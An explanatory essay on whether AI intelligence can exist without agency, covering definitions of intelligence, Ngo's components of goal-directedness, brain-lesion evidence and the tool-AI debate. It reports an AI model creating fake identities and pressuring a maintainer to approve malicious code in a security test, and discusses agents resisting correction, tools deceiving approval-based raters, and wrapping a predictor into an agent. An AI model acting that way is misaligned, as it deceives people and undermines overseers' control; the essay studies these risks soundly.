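# Whether intelligence and agency can be separated in AI, and whether incentives favour building agents

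## What do intelligence and agency mean, and what would separating them involve?

Intelligence, as most people in the AI debate use the word, is the ability to understand, predict and solve problems across many domains. Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions in order to reach goals. The two are so closely joined in humans that everyday speech rarely distinguishes them, but simpler things can have one with little or none of the other. A weather model can forecast a storm but doesn't act on the forecast. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) cites bacteria and the Venus flytrap, whose behaviour serves biological objectives with hardly any intelligence. Whether the two can stay separate in a machine whose understanding is as broad as a person's, the level that researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an open question.

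Writers on AI safety classify AI systems by how their understanding is used. A tool AI computes and displays information or options and leaves people to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term "tool AI" to the debate in 2012. An oracle only answers questions. An agent plans and acts over many steps toward a goal with little human direction. These categories can overlap. For example, navigation software is a tool when it shows a driver three routes, but it is much closer to an agent when it steers the car.

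The distinction between intelligence and agency matters because much of the worry about advanced AI is about agents. A capable agent has a reason to keep running and gather resources whatever its goal, since both help with nearly any goal, while a system that pursues no goals has no such reason. If developers could build intelligence without agency, they might get cures and proofs without creating a machine that resists correction.

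### Two definitions of intelligence

Some of the disagreement about separation comes from how people define "intelligence". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define it as the ability to acquire and use knowledge. They give the example of a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost wholly paralysed. The patient may be very intelligent and still have no means of acting on the world, so intelligence without action is coherent on this definition.

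Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, arrived somewhere else. They took well-known informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted what these had in common, and settled on a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned that phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action. The symbol μ stands for an environment, a rule that takes the same history and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves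 the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. This weighting applies Occam's razor by making simpler environments count for more. The weighted sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player wins money for correctly guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess "one". If they are biased, a player who keeps count and changes the guess will do better, and so scores higher on the formula for intelligence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, scores very low because chess is a single complicated environment with a tiny weight, and the machine can do nothing in any other. A crude program that only records which action was rewarded after which observation scores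 higher. Looking ahead also raises the score. In another toy world, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward now or climb for a larger one a turn later, and only an agent that considers the second turn will climb.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable, so Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the weighting's appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, still use the score to ground their discussion of AGI and superintelligence, though they add that they do not mean it literally.

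This second definition makes intelligence a property of agents, because only actions earn reward. A system that modelled every environment perfectly but acted at random would score the same as one that understood nothing, and the locked-in patient would do no better. Legg and Hutter granted that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective at all, but they set the case aside because such intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". That was easier to accept in 2007 than it is now, when millions of people get knowledge from language models and act on it themselves.

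So two people can disagree about whether intelligence needs agency simply because they define the terms differently. Newer definitions have the same problem. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists four properties that make an agent intelligent: motivation, predictive power, an understanding of causality and learning from experience. Yet it also allows that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could count as intelligent.

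Defining the terms does not settle the dispute, however. Legg and Hutter count any rule that maps histories to actions as an "agent", even an algorithm that prints the digits of a square root. A program that answers questions also qualifies, with answers as its actions and accuracy as its reward. The reward comes from the environment, and nothing in the formula requires the machine to contain a goal. One can therefore accept their definition and still ask whether a machine needs goals of its own to score well. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, come close to saying that it does. They call agency a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because a system that acts can compare what it expected with what happened and learn from the difference. This is a causal claim, so no choice of definition can settle it. The first definition of intelligence, as understanding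 and prediction, suits the question of separation better because it leaves the answer open.

### What agency consists of

"Agency" is harder to define than "intelligence". Software engineers use "agentic" as a technical label for programs that use tools and work by themselves. Philosophers, as *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out, use "agency" for intentional action and the mental states that cause it. Fourie (2026) reviews the rival accounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. On the traditional view, an agent must have beliefs and desires. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders replaced these requirements with a spectrum of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Enactivists, whose account is among the strictest, ground agency in the way living things maintain themselves and conclude that present language models are not agents.

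If the enactivists are right, intelligence and agency have already been separated in AI, though few people will find this reassuring. Fourie opens with a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model, created several fake identities during a cyber-security test and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Whether or not the model had desires, its behaviour raised the problems people worry about with agents. For safety, the useful accounts of agency describe what a system does and how it selects what to do.

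*AGI safety from first principles*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, offers such an account. It first distinguishes a system's design objectives, which are what designers or evolution selected it to do well, from the system's own goals. Insects sustain complex societies through evolved instincts, without needing to understand what their colonies are for. Ngo thinks the same is probably true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that learned to play video games at a high level. They are good at winning but may not represent winning as a goal. A trading program could likewise accumulate money and influence without aiming at either.

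Ngo examines three existing accounts of what it would take for a system to have a goal of its own, and finds all of them inadequate.

Expected utility theory treats an agent as something that maximises a numerical score over outcomes. But almost any behaviour maximises some score. A stone that lies still, for example, maximises a score that rewards lying still. The theory therefore doesn't rule out any way a powerful machine might behave.

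Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as an agent whenever an observer can predict it well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Ngo keeps one lesson from Dennett, that calling something an agent is a modelling choice suited to some levels of description. But Dennett's method works only when the observer already has a fair idea which goals are likely. People have that idea about each other and existing artefacts, but mostly not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. Both approaches also have difficulty with bounded rationality. For example, a beginner at chess is trying to win, but nobody could infer this from the quality of the moves.

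The last candidate definition depends on how a system works internally. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that is itself an optimiser, count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through options for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Ngo considers this a promising start, but he asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objects that the definition doesn't distinguish a planner from gradient descent, the blind step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training.

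His own proposal breaks goal-directed agency into six abilities, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A physics model could be superb and contain no representation of itself.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes. A system that follows fixed rules whatever the result scores low here.
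- Scale: its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: its parts all work toward the one plan that it judges best. People fall short of this whenever they are in two minds.
- Flexibility: it revises its plans when circumstances change, instead of repeating a routine.

Ngo does not claim that the list is complete or precise. One reader objected that the first three items together just redescribe Hubinger's optimiser and obscure the difficult question of what its objective is. Ngo replied that his version relies on the system representing the value of its choices, but admitted that he did not know how much of an improvement that was. The list is useful for showing how many ways a system can be less than fully an agent. Ngo notes that an oracle could lack planning or consequentialism, and that either gap might be enough to make it less than fully an agent.

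Bengio and colleagues instead divide agency into three "pillars", which also come in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence is knowledge together with the ability to learn and reason. They argue that a system needs all three to threaten human control, so removing any one would deal with most of the danger. Ngo's six abilities all concern a system's thinking, so they leave out affordances. A brilliant planner that loses its network connection therefore becomes much less of an agent on Bengio and colleagues' account, but not on Ngo's.

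Legg and Hutter treat agency as part of intelligence, while Bengio and colleagues do the reverse. If intelligence is a part of agency, no system can have intelligence without having some part of agency. In practice, then, separating the two means seeking high intelligence with little or no goal-directedness.

The table rates four familiar systems on the six abilities. Two of the ratings are Ngo's: he judged that a calculator probably has none of the abilities, and that a GPS navigator is somewhat consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers around congestion, but has at most a little of the rest. This report extends his scheme to a chatbot and a coding agent, and a reader could reasonably dispute some of the ratings.

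| | Calculator | Route planner | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None | None or nearly none | Some: can describe what it is and what it is for | Some: has to tell its own changes to the code from other people's |
| Planning | None | Slight: compares routes and nothing else | Moderate: writes long plans on request, for others to carry out | High: breaks a task into steps and works through them |
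| Consequentialism | None | Limited: picks the route with the earliest arrival | Unclear: may select replies for their effect or by learned habit | Fairly high: keeps edits that pass the tests and drops those that fail |
| Scale | None | One journey | One conversation | One project, over many steps |
| Coherence | None | Slight | Moderate within a conversation, little across conversations | Fairly high until the task ends |
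| Flexibility | None | Slight: recalculates after a missed turn | Moderate: changes course when corrected | High: an error message leads to a new attempt |

The hardest cell to fill in is the chatbot's consequentialism, because an observer cannot tell from a helpful reply whether the model chose it for its effect on the reader. Researchers have started to devise measurements of goal-directedness for this reason. The chatbot and the coding agent, in the last two columns, may run on the same model. The way developers make such systems explains how this is possible.

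### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolds

In pretraining, the first stage, developers show a model stretches of a very large body of text and other data, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. They then adjust the model's internal weights to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The usual score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This matters to Bengio and colleagues because such a score does not reward favouring one outcome over another. If an event happens 30 percent of the time, a predictor gets its best average score by reporting 30 percent. If successes on that event counted double, the best report would rise to about 46 percent, and the predictor would become biased toward that outcome. Bengio and colleagues therefore hold that a model that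 has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, even though it has learned a great deal about goal-directed people.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model tries something, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and the developers' algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may reflect the preferences of human raters, as in the training that turns a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues say that this stage and instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) typically make a language model goal-directed. Ngo's distinction is a reason for some care here. Training that rewards passing tests might produce a model that aims to write good code, one that aims to pass tests by any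 means, or one with many effective habits and little or no aim. All three could earn the same reward during training but behave quite differently afterwards.

A scaffold is ordinary software around a model. It sends the model a description of the task, runs the model's output as a command, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back for the next step. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a model fresh from pretraining can drive goal-directed behaviour this way. The scaffold states the goals in the input, and the model produces a sample of what a person with those goals would presumably have written. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists the usual parts of such a system as a language model, tools, skills, memory, planners, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and orchestration software.

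An agentic model is therefore different from an agentic system. A model is agentic to the extent that its own weights dispose it to choose behaviour for the outcomes that behaviour produces. A system is agentic if the model and the software around it, taken together, behave that way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four marks of agentic systems: they persist over time, run autonomously, pursue goals and operate in open environments. The paper notes that each mark is old, but their combination in one general-purpose system is new. A plain text predictor run in a loop forms an agentic system even though the model itself has no goals. A model that has been through heavy RL but is used only in a chat window is somewhat agentic, with very little to act on. The distinction matters for control, because an operator can read and delete a goal written in a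 scaffold's instructions, whereas a goal that training has spread across billions of weights is hard even to find.

### What the claim of separation asserts

Newcomers often confuse the question of whether intelligence and agency can be separated with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (something wanted for its own sake). For example, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have computing digits of pi as its only final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which nearly every combination is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, on which each combination is possible in some environment.

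Under the thesis, an intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, but neither version covers a machine with no goal. Someone could therefore accept the thesis in full and still believe that every superintelligence must want something. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the thesis, calling an absolute split between intelligence and values unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, which makes evolved intelligence thoroughly value-laden. If the same were true of machines, it would count against intelligence with no goals as much as against intelligence with arbitrary ones. However, the premise concerns evolved minds, and a network that learned from text has a different history.

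"Intelligence and agency are separable" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. The weakest claim is that a system could, in principle, match humans across most cognitive tasks while selecting little or none of its behaviour for the outcomes. A single working example would prove it. Chai and Railton note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, does not usually count as an agent, since it takes no actions beyond predicting. This offers some support for the claim, but AlphaFold is a narrow system, and a sceptic can reply that general problem-solving makes goals unavoidable.

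A stronger reading is that separation happens by default, meaning that developers who use a given training method without trying to build an agent will not get one. The claim makes sense only for a specified method, because the answer may well differ between pretraining and RL. It fails wherever training produces implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Only experiments on trained models can show how often that happens.

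The strongest reading is that intelligence and agency would stay separate under competition. This requires developers, customers and governments to leave a capable non-agent as it is while their rivals build agents. Ngo expected economic pressure to push the other way, because the most agentic systems would be the most useful. Undoing the separation also takes little skill. Bengio and colleagues, who want to build a powerful AI without goals, concede that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer with outside software, and feeding back the results.

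## Why did intelligence and agency evolve together in humans, and does the reason apply to machines?

The simplest explanation of why intelligence and agency evolved together in humans is that natural selection can act on what an animal knows only through what the animal does. An animal that understood its surroundings perfectly but never acted on that understanding would leave no more offspring than one that understood nothing.

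Suppose that 70 percent of the berries in a forest are nourishing and give an animal one unit of energy each, while the other 30 percent are poisonous and take away two. An animal that eats every berry gains an average of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 units per berry. An animal that can smell the difference correctly nine times out of ten, and eats only the berries that smell good, gains 0.63 − 0.06 = 0.57 units per berry it finds. Smell adds 0.47 units per berry, minus the energy needed to grow and run it. It would add nothing if every berry were nourishing, or if the animal ate every berry regardless of its smell.

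In the 1990s, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a general version of this idea, which he called the environmental complexity thesis. It holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity, meaning variety, in its environment. In uniform surroundings, a fixed routine works as well as a clever brain and uses fewer resources. An animal gains from sensing, remembering and choosing when conditions vary in ways that matter and there are clues to which condition holds.

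The thesis explains why cognition exists in animals, but it doesn't show that only things that act can have cognition. A capacity can remain after the use that produced it is gone. For example, people do number theory with brains that evolved for finding food and getting along with neighbours.

### Training can reward understanding directly

Selection works differently when a developer does it. Pretraining scores a model on how accurate its predictions are, whether or not anyone will act on them. A network that correctly predicts the positions of Jupiter's moons gets a good score, but the same ability would have been no use to an ape.

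Ngo's case for separability in *AGI safety from first principles* depends on this difference. He argues that agency is a set of capabilities that a system develops only if its training selects for them, not an automatic result of high intelligence. Understanding the world and changing it seem like one thing to people because natural selection favoured ancestors who acted to improve their situation. Ngo can imagine language models improving until they answer questions that no human can, while still having none of his six components of agency. He thinks that even reinforcement learning might not produce all six if the training consisted mainly of answering questions. But he expects very intelligent systems to acquire agency more easily, so on his view the separation may get harder to maintain as models improve.

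Ngo supports the argument with Moravec's paradox, which says that the skills people find most complex are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Computers beat chess champions long before robots could walk across a cluttered room. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining perception and movement, so people perceive and move without noticing how difficult it is, whereas abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard. Ngo infers that a machine that does scientific research might be easier to build than one with deeply ingrained human features such as goals and desires.

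The paradox is weaker support than it first appears, because it is about seeing and moving. Extending it to goals assumes that whatever is ancient is also hard to engineer. But bacteria pursue food with hardly any intelligence, and a scaffold can give a language model a goal in one sentence of text. Human desires, with their conflicts and attachments, may well be hard to reproduce, but a machine can count as an agent without desires that complex.

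Ngo also offers an analogy with the human visual system. It performs a difficult computation, turning patterns of light into a scene with objects and depth, yet it is not very goal-directed. Sophisticated cognition can therefore go on in something that has few or no goals of its own. However, the visual system belongs to an animal that does have goals, and it evolved because it helped animals act. Experimenters have tried to answer the separate question of whether it could develop in an animal that didn't act.

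### Drives as separate adaptations

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a narrower argument. They compare intelligence to horns and claws, which can help an animal dominate others but do not create the urge to dominate. They think people confuse intelligence with that urge because humans descend from often violent primates, for whom intelligence was key to social dominance. The connection might look less natural if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live largely alone. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

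LeCun and Zador's argument is persuasive about instincts, but it does not show that intelligence can exist without goals. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and they expect people to supply the goal. Their argument separates intelligence from particular evolved drives, a position close to the orthogonality thesis, and it would hold even if every intelligent machine had to pursue some goal.

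A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, objects that agents usually seek dominance as a means to something else, such as mates or a larger share of food. LeCun and Zador's own example fits, since they say male elephants fight because only the strongest can mate. A machine with no instinct to dominate could still have a reason to seek control if control served another goal. In humans the two causes are hard to tell apart because, as Ngo points out, evolution gave people both a direct drive toward power and the ability to reason about its uses. He adds that humanity conquered the world through many individuals each inventing a slightly better tool or exploring a little further, without anyone needing to plan over centuries.

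Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as arguing that AI has not escaped natural selection. In his view, competition among corporations and militaries already amounts to natural selection, and it will make AI systems selfish and hungry for dominance. It is plausible that AI is under selection, since developers copy the models that succeed and drop the rest. The prediction that this will make AI selfish and dominant needs more support, because the outcome depends on which traits the people doing the selecting reward. Dog breeders, for example, often selected for tameness.

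### Open-ended environments and the need to act

Ngo also gives the argument against his own position. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue their goals in an open-ended environment, where a fixed set of skills was not enough. The closest equivalent in AI is reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world, or perhaps through extended conversations. Systems that consider the long-term effects of their actions will generally do better in these settings, so training will push them toward agency. Adding competitors should strengthen the effect, because a system must then revise its plans as opponents try to thwart them. Ngo is less sure about the overall effect of interaction among many agents, since it also led to altruism in humans.

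Goals can also extend beyond the conditions that produced them, as they seem to have done in humans. Some people try to influence the world centuries from now, although selection never favoured ancestors who cared about such distant events. Ngo worries that an AI that learned modest goals in a small training environment might extend them in the same way.

His two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of training. If training a model to answer questions is enough to produce general intelligence, agency may not come with it, but agency probably will if general intelligence requires long practice at acting in a varied world. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system can learn enough from information that others have gathered or has to act for itself.

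### The kitten carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested a small part of this question on kittens. They raised the kittens in the dark except for three hours a day in a lit carousel, which held two at a time. As one kitten walked freely, a mechanism moved the other, which could not walk, through equivalent movements. Both therefore received much the same visual stimulation, but only one caused it by walking.

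Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to produce its own movements to develop visual skills of this kind.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether being carried had simply made the passive kittens reluctant to respond to what they saw. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The same kitten then passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other, which a general reluctance to move cannot explain. The team also found that passive kittens could learn a simple visual response once they were free to walk, although they needed more hours than kittens that had always walked.

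Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention. In 1988 they showed toy cars to some kittens that could not walk, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid attention learned to perceive depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to did not. Held also found that adults wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted when they walked but not when somebody pushed them in a wheelchair, but several other laboratories found adaptation in people who moved passively or not at all. By the late 1970s researchers had largely agreed that movement helps but isn't essential. The psychologist Irvin Rock thought it helps because of the information it lets a person pick up. Some later findings were closer to Held's view. People can see the same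 ambiguous pattern of motion differently depending on whether they produced the movement themselves.

Rock's explanation matters most for machines. If movement helps because it supplies information, a machine might get that information from another source, such as records of other agents' actions. If the learner has to issue the movement commands itself, records would not be enough. The kitten results don't show which is true of intelligence in general, because the tests measured how well the kittens used vision to guide their own bodies, which is the skill most likely to need practice in moving. Even the passive kittens also had needs and attention of their own.

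### People who reason but rarely start anything

Neurologists have found a different kind of separation in adults with damage to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select and start actions. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients who became strikingly inert after toxic brain damage, although their intellectual capacities were normal. Their inertia went away when somebody stimulated them. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual function. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) named the syndrome and noted that patients typically report an empty mind when nothing outside prompts them.

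*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a patient who became apathetic after strokes at the age of 41. He had been outgoing but became withdrawn. He lost his job and then did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been keen on music, but after moving flats he never set up his stereo. Yet his verbal and non-verbal IQ were in the normal range, he moved normally, and he did not meet the criteria for depression on several scales.

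Adam and colleagues gave KD a task in which he earned money by moving his eyes to a target as soon as a light turned green. The reward fell steeply with delay, from 150 pence at the instant it turned green to about 9 pence after 280 milliseconds, a typical delay for people who waited for green. He could earn more by anticipating the light, but risked a 10-pence fine for moving too early. Healthy volunteers made 42 percent of their eye movements early, and half of those were successful anticipations. KD made 8 percent early and showed no sign of improving. An hour after one dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, his early movements rose from 14 percent at the start of the session to 43 percent at the end. A drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors later gave a larger improvement, and he became more motivated and sociable.

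The separation is less clean in many other patients. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, note that the syndrome often comes with impaired planning and mental flexibility. Their patient LD had both the syndrome and these cognitive impairments after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. Between 15 months and three years after the injury, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 percent, and he began choosing films and going shopping without prompting. His cognitive scores barely changed. Motivation can evidently recover even if planning does not, just as KD's reasoning survived the loss of motivation. This suggests that the two depend on partly separate circuits, although Riveros and colleagues found very few patients who show the split.

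Some researchers go further and treat motivation as a separate function. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* places it between emotion and action. Levy and Dubois, in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (2006), define apathy as a reduction in voluntary, goal-directed behaviour and divide its causes into emotional, cognitive and auto-activation problems. The cognitive category shows that agency depends on intelligence, even if intelligence can exist without much agency.

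These patients acquired their knowledge and reasoning over decades as ordinary people who wanted things and went after them. They now resemble natural oracles, since they answer when asked and otherwise do little. Their condition shows that an adult brain can keep much of its intelligence after losing the ability to start actions by itself, but not that a brain could have developed that intelligence without the ability. The same goes for the patient with locked-in syndrome, who learned about the world before the paralysis.

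Normal IQ scores are also weak evidence of how well a patient would do on a project lasting months, because the examiner's questions supply the outside prompting that relieves the syndrome. KD, for example, could not return to work. And a patient who tries to solve a puzzle on request is still pursuing a goal, even though somebody else provided it.

### Brains and language-model agents

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares the order in which brains and AI agents acquire prediction and control. Control came first in living things. Even the bacterium *E. coli* senses chemicals and steers toward better surroundings. Nervous systems later added layers that predict the results of possible actions, usually without replacing the older layers. In a human, fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body upright and breathing, while higher ones choose between competing actions.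 The paper treats prediction in brains as a by-product of the need for control, and stresses that the parts of a brain that predict are tightly connected to those that move muscles and store memories.

Developers build language-model agents in the opposite order, first training a model to predict and then adding the scaffold. The paper calls the boundary between the model and its scaffold the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division of mind from body. The scaffold typically handles memory, permissions and the decision to stop, and the model receives information about them only when the scaffold writes it into the model's input.

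The arrangement works because agents produced the text. A repair manual or a computer program records what people found out by trying things, correcting mistakes and keeping what worked, so a model trained on such records can learn some of what they found without repeating the trials. But the paper also lists weaknesses. Small changes to the format of the input can alter the system's behaviour, and a model that learned from records may describe a plan fluently but misjudge whether it can carry it out. Further training on the results of its own actions reduces such misjudgements but does not eliminate them.

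The Cartesian cut describes where control sits when the system runs, which is not quite the same as the line between intelligence and agency. A model with strong goals from reinforcement learning could still operate behind the cut. The cut is also getting weaker. As developers train models on long sequences of tool use, the models learn when to stop and how to recover from errors, which the surrounding software used to decide. The paper predicts that this trend will continue unless something counteracts it.

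Much of the brain's organisation may reflect limited energy, development and accidents of ancestry, and have little to do with what general intelligence requires, so the paper does not conclude that AI must become more like a brain. It leaves open whether models trained only on human records can become robust agents or need to interact with the world.

### What one evolutionary history can show

Every intelligent animal descends from ancestors that acted, because a lineage that understood but did nothing would have died out. Biologists would therefore find no intelligent non-agents in nature whether or not such minds are possible, so their absence is not evidence for or against their possibility.

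Natural selection for success in a varied world produced general intelligence at least once, and the resulting creatures had goals that went well beyond anything selection had favoured. A developer who trains an AI by a similar method should take this precedent seriously. It is much weaker evidence about a system trained only on prediction, because nothing in the history of life resembles that procedure.

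A successful text predictor could show that an individual system can acquire much of the understanding humans gained by acting, without acting in the world itself. That is all someone hoping to build a useful non-agent needs. It would not show that understanding can arise without any action, because the predictor's training data already contains the results of many human actions.

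## Does solving hard problems require pursuing goals?

A system might learn a great deal without acting but still need goals to use that knowledge to solve hard problems. A chemist looking for a new drug, for example, has far more candidate molecules than anyone could test, so much of the work is deciding which few to test. Several writers have argued that a machine good at such decisions is already an agent, or will soon behave like one.

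### Reporting a plan instead of carrying it out

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, disagreed about whether a powerful AI would have to act. Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute, which worked on making AI agents safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky thought a simpler kind of AI might make much of that work unnecessary. He pictured a two-line program. The first line would use a body of data to predict what would happen if a given action were taken, and the second would print the prediction. If the program's prediction methods were as good as a human's, and it had better hardware and more data, he thought it would amount to an AGI.

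*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces part of a 2012 essay in which Karnofsky developed the idea. A tool and an agent both start by calculating, from existing data, which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can make the program display the result instead of acting on it. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and shows the best one, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another.

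Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He said it could work from a fixed set of data and, where more would help, explain to its users what to collect and why. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool.

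Tallinn objected that the arrangement was unstable because a trivial "master" program could repeatedly ask the predictor for the best action and carry it out. Bengio and colleagues later conceded much the same about their own design. Tallinn's example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain power. The objection is serious for anyone who plans to release a tool, but it does not show that the tool was an agent before someone added the master program.

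### What happens inside the calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a phrase like "calculate the best action" conceals the difficult and dangerous parts, though he did not claim that tool AI was impossible. Karnofsky had sketched a loop that tries every possible action, predicts its result, scores it and reports the winner. No computer can do this for a serious problem. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> plans, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Even route planners use shortcuts instead of checking every route. The answer therefore depends on both which plans the system readily generates and how it scores them.

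Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check whether a sequence of moves solves the puzzle, but computer scientists needed about 30 years to write a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves. They did it by studying the deep structure of the puzzle and inventing new software. A tool that outdid them would also need to do original research, which Google Maps does not do. This shows that the calculation must be very capable, but it might still have no aims outside the puzzle.

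Yudkowsky's stronger point is that a tool may not be able to display its reasoning in a form people can check. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and a player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, nobody can tell by inspecting it whether the protein will fold as promised. The obvious remedy is to give the tool credit for plans that people understand or accept, but this makes its score depend on how people react to its output. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

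Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents*. Suppose people ask a tool for ways to prevent human suffering, and it lists "kill everyone" and "cure all diseases". They would choose the second, and being able to choose is the advantage of a tool. But a real plan would be a long series of payments, emails and computer commands, so people would have to rely on the tool's summary. A badly designed summariser could describe either plan as a cure. Letting people pick the best of several summaries would not help, because they wouldn't know what the summaries described. Armstrong concluded that summarising was nearly the whole problem.

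Katja Grace suggested a way to avoid some of this in *Superintelligence 16* (2014), her notes for a group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A tool can search for a plan that would work if somebody followed it, or for a message that would have the desired effect if somebody read it. Suppose a factory owner wants more paperclips. Plan A would make 1,000 but sounds so alarming that the owner has only a 1 percent chance of agreeing to it. Plan B would make 500, and the owner has a 90 percent chance of agreeing because it sounds so appealing. A tool that scores plans by their results if carried out ranks A first, and the owner would almost certainly refuse it. A tool that scores messages by what happens after the owner reads them gives A an average of 10 paperclips and B an average of 450, so it ranks the more persuasive plan first. Grace admits that the owner might still overlook something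 perverse in a plan from the first tool, but that tool would not have designed the plan to hide it.

The danger of manipulation depends heavily on how the tool scores its answers. Selecting answers for people's approval creates a built-in incentive to deceive that selecting for accuracy does not. This is a problem for developers because human approval is one of the easiest things to train a model on, and human raters often approve answers that are fluent but wrong.

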